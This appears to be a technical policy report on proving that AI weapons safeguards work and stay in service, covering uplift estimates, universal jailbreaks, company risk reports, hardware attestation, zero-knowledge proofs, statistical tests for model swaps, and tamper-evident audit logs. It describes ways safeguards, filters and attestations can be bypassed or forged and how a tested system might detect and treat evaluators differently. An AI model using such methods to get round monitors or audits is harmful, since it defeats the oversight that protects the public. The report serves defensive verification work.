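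The most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. An assistant that makes a project look feasible may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. If its release raised the number of attempts in the example from 10 to 15 a year, the risk with safeguards would be 0.0069 and the uplift 0.0041, more than double the original figure. Even perfect safeguards would leave an uplift of 0.0014, because there would be five more attempts a year using the internet alone. Fear of being reported could instead reduce the number of attempts. A cautious developer would use a higher number of attempts for $R_{\text{post}}$ than for $R_{\text{none}}$, but there is little data for choosing it.

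The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Amazon's uplift study gives a reason to doubt this, because the AI model it tested improved the operational side of existing chemical plans, including how to avoid detection. An assistant might also make a successful attack more damaging. If it doubled the damage per success, the uplift in the example would be 0.0064, about three and a half times the original figure.

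The formula also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, however long each one takes. In practice, people would skip the requests that are hardest to get answered, so they would do better than the formula predicts. The assumption can also produce a negative uplift. If nobody could ever get past the safeguards, the formula would assume that novices spend all their time trying, and the uplift would be $-0.0028$. Real novices would give up on the assistant and carry on without it. A developer can correct for this by using the larger of $p_{\text{post}}$ and $p_{\text{none}}$ at each point in time.

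The remaining assumptions are that novices need at least two weeks to succeed, that they benefit from only a fixed number of requests per day, and that attempts are independent. The first two exclude the case where someone gets a complete plan in one sitting. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it can't be confident whether that would give a non-expert meaningful uplift, though it expects sustained help to matter much more. The expected number of successes is the same whether or not attempts are independent, but a shared jailbreak could concentrate several successes in one year, which an average wouldn't show.

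Clymer and colleagues call their formula "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say this kind of case is hard to make if a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, if there are many routes to it, or if it can happen within days. If every input is cautious, the estimates may raise alarms too often and burden developers unnecessarily. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the case as one path among several. A developer could instead argue that the model is harmless even without safeguards, or that society has become better at withstanding attacks, which would lower $D$ or the chance of success.

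Goemans and colleagues reject numerical thresholds for now, because they think a number would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. Clymer and colleagues reply, in effect, that an uncertain model is usually better than none. If experts can estimate attempts, damage and the added chance of success only to within a factor of three each, and all three errors are in the same direction, the estimated uplift could be 27 times too high or too low. In the example, it could range from 0.00007 to 0.049. A single figure would mislead a regulator, but the calculation shows which inputs matter most, which a verdict of "low risk" does not. The sensible compromise is to require the calculation with a range for each input.

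### How fast a developer must respond

Safeguards that pass a test before release may fail later. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and correct the deployment within a month of finding that the risk is heading above the threshold. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To find out whether a one-month response is fast enough, they simulated the worst case. Novices begin attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. Averaged over many runs, the risk rises quickly and then levels off. Under the example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within one month was fast enough.

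The three months start when the jailbreak appears and the one month starts when the developer discovers the danger, so the developer has about two months to notice. The margin also depends on how close the service already was to the threshold. If risk rises at a steady rate and takes three months to climb from half the threshold to the threshold itself, it would take only 18 days to get there from nine tenths. A regulator should therefore ask for the margin at the service's actual level of risk.

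The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak might well attract more people, which would shorten the margin.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak provides some evidence about response times. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government issued its order on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic restored access 19 days later, on 1 July. The order covered only people who were not US citizens, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were citizens.

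That is well within a month, and it shows that a developer can shut off a major model quickly. But Anthropic acted on a government order, so the episode is weak evidence that a developer would withdraw a profitable model when its own risk estimate exceeded a threshold.

A developer may also be unable to restrict all access to its model. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of both companies told a British parliamentary committee they would act on credible evidence that a model was dangerous, but said that other firms also serve their models on infrastructure the developers do not fully control. A promise to respond within a month should therefore cover every company that offers the model, or name any it excludes.

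### What companies published in 2026

The chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February risk report is probably the closest thing to a public safety case on weapons in 2026. An earlier report, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), argued in redacted form that the company's safeguards met its own standard. The 2026 report covers all of Anthropic's models and rates their contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible".

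Anthropic makes an inability argument for its weaker models, which it says could give attackers only limited uplift even if fully accessible. For stronger models it makes a control argument. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks that do not make the answers much worse. It knew of none circulating publicly since May 2025, when it launched stronger filters and a bounty that now pays up to $45,000. An average of more than 100 people a month had taken part in the bounty. Participants and outside red teams found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. It admits the fixes took longer than it had hoped, but does not say how long.

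The report does not give a number of attempts, a chance of success or a threshold. Anthropic explains that it does not know enough about who the attackers would be, that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and that its tests use proxies for the real tasks. These are honest reasons, but without the numbers a regulator can only follow the argument, not recalculate the result.

One number in the report could go into an uplift model. Anthropic's earlier analysis expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Suppose the safeguards in the invented example fail completely for a fraction $q$ of the year, and that every day of access is equally useful. The average uplift is then

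$$0.0018\,(1-q)+0.0252\,q,$$

which is 0.0041 if $q$ is one tenth and 0.0065 if $q$ is one fifth. Isolated days would probably help an attacker less than this suggests. But one day in five adds up to 73 days a year, and a single unbroken run of 73 days would be long enough for much of the project that Anthropic describes. A provider should report the longest gap as well as the total.

The report also considers other ways to get persistent help, such as finding or buying a private jailbreak, abusing an exemption from the filters, and stealing the model. Ruling out the dangers on such a list does not show that a developer would withstand one it missed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, makes this objection to the misalignment section of the August report, which considers eight pathways.

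A danger of this kind was already present when the February report came out. In it, Anthropic described who could use its stronger models without the real-time filters: up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters also did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Contractors are a less worrying group than anonymous users, but there were far more of them than the few hundred in the report's last category.

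Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

The worked case would have missed this failure too. Its evidence that safeguards will stay in place is the developer's own policy and the view that outsiders are unlikely to remove them, but no outsider was involved here. The gap also lasted eleven months, far longer than the simulation's three-month margin, so a fast repair would not have helped without faster detection.

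A promise to keep safeguards in place can also have exceptions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic commits to keeping at least its current enhanced protections for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI promises only to stay "more protective than the other AI developer". A safety case that assumes OpenAI's present level of safeguards would have to be redone if OpenAI used this exception.

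The same framework calls for a Safeguards Report that matches each route to severe harm with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and assesses the remaining risk. That is most of what a safety case needs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes the company's risk process under Californian and European rules, but not what that process found for a particular model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) does make an argument about a particular model, Claude Mythos Preview, but addresses the danger that the model acts against its developer's wishes.

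Outside reviewers can assess whether the evidence in such a document supports its conclusion. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a different part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of risk reports. According to thezvi, the trust did not request one for the August report, which disclosed the eleven-month gap.

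## Proving that the tested system is the one in service

All the evidence so far describes a particular system on particular dates, with one set of weights, one set of filters and one system prompt (the standing instructions a provider places before every conversation). The provider can change any of these the next day and keep the model's name. Google evidently made such a change to Gemini 3.1 Pro between SecureBio's two runs. A provider can also lose track of its own setup, as Anthropic did when its filters failed to run on contractors' traffic for eleven months.

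A provider can state in writing that the system has not changed since it was tested. A technical proof would let a regulator check that statement without receiving the weights. There are three ways to get one: hardware that signs a record of what it runs, a mathematical proof about the calculation, and a statistical comparison of the service's replies. The first two need a more exact name for the tested system than "Gemini 3.1 Pro".

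### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, usually 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing just one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. Trial and error would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. Even finding any two files that share a hash would take about $2^{128}$, which is far beyond what any computer can do.

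If a red-team report includes the hash of the weights, anyone who later holds the weights file can check that it is the one that was tested. The provider can publish the hash because it doesn't reveal the weights. The hash is a commitment, meaning a short value that fixes a file or message without revealing it.

Short or predictable messages need an extra step, because an outsider could hash every likely message and look for a match. An evaluator who wants to commit to a list of questions $m$ therefore picks a long random number $r$ and publishes

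$$c = H(r \,\|\, m),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that $m$ follows directly after $r$. When the evaluator later reveals $r$ and $m$ to the regulator, the regulator can recompute $c$. If the evaluator published $c$ before the test, this shows that nobody replaced the questions after seeing the answers. A company could commit to its pass mark in the same way.

The hash has to cover everything that affects a reply. One way to do this is to hash each part and then hash the list of hashes:

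$$h_{\text{system}} = H(h_{\text{weights}} \,\|\, h_{\text{filters}} \,\|\, h_{\text{prompt}} \,\|\, h_{\text{settings}} \,\|\, h_{\text{code}}).$$

If the provider also discloses the separate hashes, a regulator can see which part has changed. But if a setting outside the hash can switch off a filter, the provider can switch it off and the hash will still match. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for such schemes to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits found a gap of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI processing.

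A hash also changes when the provider improves the system. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer repairs weaknesses every day, so the hash would change every day. A rule that required a full retest for each new hash would penalize the provider for repairing its safeguards. A more sensible rule would let a provider update its filters after a short automatic test and require a new red-team exercise when the weights change.

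Publishing a hash doesn't prove that the provider uses the file. It could publish the hash of a carefully tested system and run another.

### How trusted hardware links a test to a service

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes three properties of such environments: the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the host system never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The measurement is a hash, and the signed statement is called an attestation. The manufacturer certifies the signing key, so someone can verify the signature remotely.

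*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these properties to test a secret model on secret questions and to link the result to later conversations.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the questions.
2. An environment starts up from published software. It creates a public key, which others can use to send it secrets, and the hardware signs an attestation that covers both the software and the key.
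3. The provider and the auditor each check this attestation. The provider then encrypts the model for that environment, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions. Neither can read the other's files.
4. The environment decrypts and hashes the files. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test code can tamper with the record.
5. Only one overall result leaves the environment. The hardware signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
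6. When the service starts, a new environment retrieves the statement and hashes the model that the provider loads. If the hashes differ, it stops.
7. The user's software checks the new environment's attestation before it sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a further signed statement that ties together the model, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

If the provider changes the model between the test and the service, the hashes no longer match. The provider also never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, which removes one of the main weaknesses of refusal tests. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could keep the last statement as evidence, so that someone who received a dangerous answer could prove to a regulator that it came from a model that had passed the audit.

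A regulator can make the same check as a user. Gloria Z points out that any third party can request an attestation and review the code without seeing anyone's conversations. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run AI services of this type to convince customers that the company itself cannot read their data. A regulator would want the same technology to show that every request passes through the safeguards.

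### What the protection costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. These enclaves could not use a GPU, the kind of processor that normally runs language models, so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight and ran it on ordinary processors. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. On the general-knowledge benchmark, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a GPU.

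A provider would rather serve the uncompressed model, so the protocol optionally has the hardware certify that the compressed version came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues say an audit of one version can then stand in for an audit of the other. Applying this to weapons requires separate evidence, because compression could change which requests the model refuses.

The prototype was also slow, producing 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. If each reply is 300 tokens long, running BioTIER's 542 requests ten times would take about ten days instead of a little over two hours. According to the paper's price table, the protected version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper says the cost was 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio is for ordinary processors without any protection.

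GPUs with built-in protection have since removed most of this penalty. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on one GPU with the protected mode on and off. Protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 15.0 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 17.5 per cent for one with 30 billion. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides by the slower speed, and those figures are the extra capacity a provider would need to serve the same traffic. The first token also took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive. The researchers measured only speed and make no claim about how secure their setup was, because they had left a check on the startup software switched off.

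*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) adds the measurements that an audit needs to the same kind of hardware. For a test, the system signs hashes of the model, the test set and the score, together with a separate attestation from the GPU. For a conversation, it signs hashes of the question, the reply and everything said before. This adds less than 11 per cent to the time common operations take, on top of the overhead of the protected mode. Hashing a huge training set from disk is much slower, and in one experiment it lengthened a job from 5.5 hours to 9.6. A set of weapons questions, however, is small enough to hash in a moment.

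The models in these two studies are far smaller than those leading companies serve, which need many GPUs at once. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limitation. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts the links between GPUs, and a remote user can check the processor and the GPUs together. This probably removes the main technical obstacle to attesting a large model, although the overhead may differ from that on one GPU.

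Each new audit has so far needed its own protocol. *Cove*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, offers reusable parts that several parties who distrust each other can combine. A regulator could then review the parts once instead of a new design for every company. Cove's developers have published the code and used it to run a confidential benchmark from start to finish on Intel hardware. Lawfare reports that the non-profit OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic have also tried the basic idea, in a demonstration where the parties could inspect code before it ran on private data from several organisations.

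### A genuine attestation of a weak filter

A provider could also leave the model outside the protected environment and prove only that a filter checked each reply. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through a small public program that contains the filter. The hardware measures this program when it starts. The developer then loads the agent, which stays secret. The attestation contains the program's measurement and a hash $H(x, r)$ of the request $x$ and the reply $r$. The user compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, compares the hash with one computed from the conversation, and checks the signature.

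The researchers made 210 attempts to alter the filter's code, the attestation or the reply, and the check caught them all. Generating and filtering replies took 25 to 38 per cent longer than on an unprotected machine. Producing an attestation added 0.1 seconds, and verifying it took about 0.005 seconds. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as a typical unprotected one that could run the agent, but still only 19 cents an hour.

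In a test on toxic conversations, the filter caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. Every attestation was still genuine, because the filter had run. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such an attestation as proof of safety. They add that a dishonest developer can study the public filter and practise getting past it.

That second problem is serious for weapons, and companies such as Meta keep details of their safeguards secret because of it. A regulator could get around it by examining a secret filter and publishing only the hash of the approved version. Users would then check that the attested hash matches the approved one. They would have to trust the regulator's judgement of the filter, but not the company's claim to be running it.

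The prototype also called OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and the filter's own model through outside services. Its attestation showed which program had sent those requests and where, but not which model had answered. To prove something about a model, a provider has to run that model inside the protected hardware.

### Where the hardware can fail

Chip makers designed this protection mainly for customers who rent machines and want to keep their data from the cloud company. In a weapons audit, the regulator wants protection from the provider, which may own the building that houses the machines. That makes physical attacks a much greater concern.

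Physical attacks on attestation work on current hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one disclosed in October 2025, in which researchers with physical access to an Intel machine forged an attestation. Its measurements were meaningless, but it passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. Intel and AMD both treat attacks of this kind as out of scope for their products, and AMD plans no firmware updates. Chantasantitam and colleagues also treat physical attacks as out of scope. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before the disclosure, relied on memory encryption to keep out attackers with physical access. Their prototype ran on Amazon's hardware, but they describe the protocol as compatible with Intel's and AMD's.

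*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root secret that attestations depend on in the first AMD processors with the company's current type of protection. Anyone with such a secret can sign false attestations that look genuine. A regulator therefore needs to keep a list of the processor types and software versions it accepts, and update it whenever researchers find a new weakness.

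The chip maker, or anyone else who controls its certification keys, could also in principle produce a valid attestation for a machine that does not exist. This risk may be tolerable for a national regulator checking an AI company, since the chip maker has little reason to risk its reputation for one customer. Rival states checking each other would find it much harder to accept, and this is the case that worries Gloria Z most.

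Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers. A cheat would then have to break every machine to forge a consistent result. But breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions, so the provider and the regulator may disagree about how many manufacturers to use. Keeping the machines in a building the provider does not control would help against physical attacks without creating this conflict.

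### Traffic on other machines

An attestation covers one environment. As Gloria Z explains, the operator can start a second environment on the same machine with a different model or no monitoring, and the first attestation will not reveal it.

Private AI services deal with this by having the user's software refuse to connect to an environment it does not recognise. This works because the user wants the protection. Someone who wants help building a weapon would prefer the unprotected machine and would skip the check. A regulator therefore has to know about all the provider's traffic, including traffic from people who never asked for an attestation.

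Random inspection is one option. By the $3/n$ rule for refusal tests, if 1 per cent of traffic goes to unapproved machines, an inspector who makes 300 connections has about a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one. This assumes that the provider can't recognise the inspector and that the inspector can reach every kind of traffic. Inspectors posing as ordinary customers would not have found the gap in Anthropic's filters, because the contractors used separate platforms. Comparing a list of every route to the model with records of computer or electricity use would have been more likely to find it.

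NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a reference design for protected AI services in which the weights become readable only inside the measured software, after a separate authority has checked the evidence and released the key. This protects a model provider from the company that hosts its model, but it does not stop the provider, which trained the model, from keeping another copy and running it elsewhere.

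### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing anything else about the calculation's secret inputs. It needs no special hardware, so physical attacks on chips don't affect it. For a language model, the provider would proceed in four steps.

1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a commitment $c$ to the weights $W$.
2. **Circuit.** Software translates the model into a long, fixed list of simple operations on whole numbers, mostly additions and multiplications. Steps that do not fit this form use tables of precomputed values.
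3. **Proof.** The provider runs the model on an input $x$, gets the output $y$, and computes a proof that it knows weights that match $c$ and give $y$ for $x$.
4. **Check.** The regulator checks the proof against $c$, $x$ and $y$ without seeing $W$.

It may seem odd that anyone can check a huge calculation without repeating it. A simple example shows how this is possible. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that $WX = Y$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and columns. Multiplying them again takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Instead, the checker can pick a random column of numbers $v$ and test whether

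$$W(Xv) = Yv.$$

This check takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, which for $n = 4096$ is about 1,400 times fewer than recomputing $Y$. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime $p$, a wrong $Y$ passes with probability at most $1/p$, which is less than one in a billion billion for a prime near $2^{61}$. The checker has to see $W$ in this version, but zero-knowledge systems keep $W$ hidden by making related random checks on committed values.

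*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layers, the successive stages of a language model's calculation. The provider hashes the numbers that pass from each layer to the next and proves each layer separately, which lets many computers share the work. The verifier compares the weight commitment with the model's announced identity and accepts only if every check passes. For small models, the proof is about 7 kilobytes per layer.

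In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (2024), South and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs for evaluations. The provider would prove that a model with secret weights had achieved a stated score, and could later prove that a particular reply came from the same model. Schnabl and colleagues rejected this approach for their own audits because it was orders of magnitude slower than trusted hardware.

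Cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations are still slow to produce, though they have become faster. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured an average of 526 seconds on ordinary processors to prove a calculation with 16 tokens of context by GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with less than a billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with an earlier system called zkLLM, whose proof took 2.4 seconds to verify. The fastest recent figures come from *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which reports 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, each on a 512-token input. These systems ran on different machines, so the figures do not show a clear trend. *zkLLMPoT* also concerns proofs about training, and a proof of chat replies might take more or less time.

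In those last results, the larger model had 104 times as many parameters as the smaller one, but its proof took only 8.3 times as long. If the same relationship held for a trillion-parameter model, a proof would take about 16 minutes. That model would be 77 times larger than any in the experiment, so the estimate may be badly wrong.

At 130.6 seconds per reply, a service that gives a million replies a day would need about 1,500 such provers running day and night to prove them all. Proving all 5,420 replies in a full BioTIER run would take one prover eight days, which is slow but feasible. Spot checks on the live service would be faster. The provider would first commit to a log of all its replies, and the regulator would then choose 300 at random for it to prove. One prover could do this in about 11 hours, and the check would have at least a 95 per cent chance of catching a provider that had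 used another model for 1 per cent of its replies.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a faster method. The provider commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and later reveals only the numbers along one path through the model. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. However, the provider must also reveal the weights on that path, and checking one path gives weaker evidence than proving the whole calculation.

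The proof covers only what is in the circuit, whatever the method. Proving the model's calculation shows nothing about a separate filter unless the provider puts the filter in the circuit too. The circuit also works with whole numbers, so the provider has to round the model's weights, and the proof describes the real service only if the provider serves that rounded version.

### Testing from outside whether the model has changed

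A regulator can also check whether the model has changed without the provider's help. Every language model has its own patterns of output, such as which word it uses most often when several would do. An evaluator can collect replies on the day of the audit, collect more later, and test whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same model.

Researchers developed these tests mostly to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and deliver a cheaper one. A careful cheat would swap the model for only some requests, which is much harder to detect. Suppose that a certain kind of answer has probability $a$ with the audited model and $b$ with another, and that the provider sends a share $\lambda$ of requests to the other. The frequency of that answer changes by only $\lambda(b-a)$. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection, the evaluator needs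 about

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,a(1-a)}{\lambda^2(b-a)^2}$$

requests. If $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.8$, that is about 17 requests for a complete swap. If the provider swaps the model for one request in ten, it is about 1,700, because the number grows with the square of $1/\lambda$.

A more efficient test looks for replies that the audited model would almost never give. If $a$ is close to zero, $b$ is 0.3 and a different model answers one request in ten, about 100 requests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such reply. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this kind of evidence in *API-TAIL*. Their test detected 10 per cent substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, and a few minutes of GPU time to score the replies.

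Avoiding false alarms is harder, because honest providers run the same model on different hardware and software, which changes the replies slightly. An evaluator therefore can't treat every difference as cheating. Mei and colleagues designed their test to allow for this variation, and it stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services they tried. However, scoring the replies requires a copy of the model. A copy is easy to get for an open-weight model, but the provider of a closed model would have to supply the scores or give an auditor access to the weights.

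*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) avoids this requirement by working from the returned text alone. The evaluator asks the model to generate things at random, which models do in characteristic ways. The evaluator can use a small pilot to predict how many requests the full test will need, and can use the results to estimate the share of traffic that went to another model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) finds that such tests may miss a change of model mid-conversation, because the new model can inherit signs of the previous model's identity from the text already there.

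For weapons, the main difficulty is that the provider could change the safeguards without changing the model. A filter for biological weapons affects very few conversations, so if the provider switched it off, replies to ordinary questions would stay the same and a test of the model's identity would not detect the change. The evaluator therefore has to send requests that should trigger the filter. SecureBio's second run of BioTIER did this and revealed changes that a test with ordinary questions might well have missed.

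The number of requests an evaluator needs depends on the size of the change to be detected. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 95 to 85 per cent, an evaluator needs about 140 separate hazardous requests in each run. Detecting a fall from 98 to 96 per cent takes about 1,140. This smaller fall would double the number of harmful answers, yet the evaluator could easily miss it with a test set of ordinary size. Sending so many hazardous requests also makes the evaluator conspicuous, and the provider might ban the account, or recognise the test and treat it differently.

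### How the three methods compare

| | Trusted hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs | Statistical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they show | An approved system ran in a particular environment | Committed weights produced a particular reply | The replies resemble the audited system's, with a known error rate |
| Whom the regulator must trust | The chip maker, and anyone with physical access | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound | The evaluator |
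| What they show about filters | Whether they ran, if the measurement includes them | Whether they ran, if the circuit includes them | Whether they respond to the requests sent |
| Cost | About a fifth more capacity on one GPU | About two minutes for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model | A few hundred requests, or over a thousand for small changes |
| Readiness | In commercial use for privacy, at the prototype stage for audits | Research | Usable now, with the best results on open-weight models |

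Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods that could cover every reply of a large service at an acceptable price. Its weaknesses matter most if a provider is willing to attack its own machines, which is a much bigger step than quietly loosening a filter. Statistical tests are less exact, but they need no cooperation and can cover machines the provider has not declared. A regulator would do well to use both. Zero-knowledge proofs could become a useful third check, particularly for disputes over a single reply, where minutes or even hours of computing would be acceptable.

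### The quality of the test

All these methods verify which computation ran, but not whether the test was a good one. A provider could choose 20 crude requests, have the hardware attest that its model refused all of them, and publish the result in a public log. The proof would be valid, but the model's true failure rate on similar requests could still be 14 per cent.

Secrecy makes such a test harder to spot, because the public sees only a hash of the questions. Someone with the right clearance has to read the questions themselves and judge whether they cover the routes to harm. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, this happens when the auditor and the regulator agree on the test, before any cryptography begins. If the regulator approves the questions without understanding them, no later step will correct the mistake.

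Much of the best evidence also comes from people, and hardware attestation cannot verify the results of an eight-week laboratory trial or how persistent a red team was. Researchers can still link their results to a specific system. Their software could check the service's attestation before each session and save it with the results. The final report would then list the exact versions that participants used or attacked, and a regulator could compare them with the version in service.

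Uplift studies should use an unsafeguarded model, which has different weights from the public one, so the two hashes can never match. The provider can instead prove that both models came from the same original. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can attest to a round of further training by signing the hashes of the starting model, the training data and the result, and a provider could link several such statements into a chain. The regulator would then know that the study had tested a model closely related to the one in service. It would still need evidence that the public model's further training had added no dangerous ability. It could get this by removing the safeguards from the public model and repeating part of the capability tests.

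## Logs and monitoring after release

A provider can release a system with well-tested safeguards and then let them lapse without noticing, as Anthropic did with its contractors' traffic. To show that the safeguards kept working, a provider needs an audit log, which is a record of requests, decisions and changes that an outsider can check later. The log is also the best evidence of what people tried to do with the model.

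### What the log must record

Gloria Z describes a basic log entry for AI workloads that records which model a server ran, when it ran, and its input and output, with hashes in place of the private data. This would show which model answered. To check a claim about weapons, a regulator also has to know what the safeguards did and what happened to the user.

| Record | What a regulator can learn from it |
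|---|---|
| System version, as hashes of the weights, prompt and code | Whether the request went to the system that evaluators tested |
| Filter settings, and whether each filter ran | Whether the safeguards were on for this user |
| Flagged requests, with the category and score | What the automated monitoring noticed |
| Decision (answered, refused, blocked, or passed to a weaker model) | Whether the person got help |
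| Human review, with its time, outcome and reason | Whether anyone looked, and how soon |
| Account action, and any known link to earlier accounts | Whether the person could carry on |
| Each change to the safeguards, with its date, approver and test result | Whether protection weakened after the test |

The software that runs the model should write each log entry, and the filter should only add its result. If the filter wrote the entries, traffic that bypassed it would not be logged, and a service with its filters off would produce the same clean log as a service that nobody misused. If the serving software had written the entries at Anthropic, they would have shown the contractors' traffic with no filter result, and someone would probably have noticed in less than eleven months.

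### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A log that the provider can quietly edit is worth little more than its word. The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the new entry $e_i$ and the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

If the provider publishes the latest hash in the log's hash chain every day, it can't alter, delete or insert an older entry without contradicting a hash that others already have. But to prove that one entry belongs to the chain, it has to supply every later entry. With a billion entries, that could be 32 gigabytes even if each entry were only a 32-byte hash.

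A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of website certificates, the files that let a browser check that a site is genuine. Suppose a log has four entries, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The provider hashes each one, so that $h_a = H(0 \,\|\, a)$ and so on, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, is left:

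$$h_{ab}=H(1\,\|\,h_a\,\|\,h_b),\qquad h_{cd}=H(1\,\|\,h_c\,\|\,h_d),\qquad \text{root}=H(1\,\|\,h_{ab}\,\|\,h_{cd}).$$

The 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

To prove that $c$ is in the log, the provider supplies $c$, $h_d$ and $h_{ab}$. The regulator computes $h_c$, combines it with $h_d$ to get $h_{cd}$, combines that with $h_{ab}$, and compares the result with the published root. This inclusion proof uses two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a billion entries therefore needs about $\log_2 10^9 \approx 30$ hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

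A consistency proof lets a regulator that stored only the previous day's root check that the provider has only added to the log, leaving all earlier entries unchanged and in the same order. If entries $e$ and $f$ arrive the next day, the new root is $H(1 \,\|\, \text{old root} \,\|\, h_{ef})$. The provider supplies $h_{ef}$, and the regulator combines it with the old root to check the new one. For a log of $n$ entries, the proof needs at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+1$ hashes, or 31 for a billion entries.

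The provider can also delete conversations without breaking the tree. If it hashes each one together with a long random number, it can later erase both the text and the number and keep only the hash. The remaining hash shows that a record existed, but nobody can use it to recover the contents.

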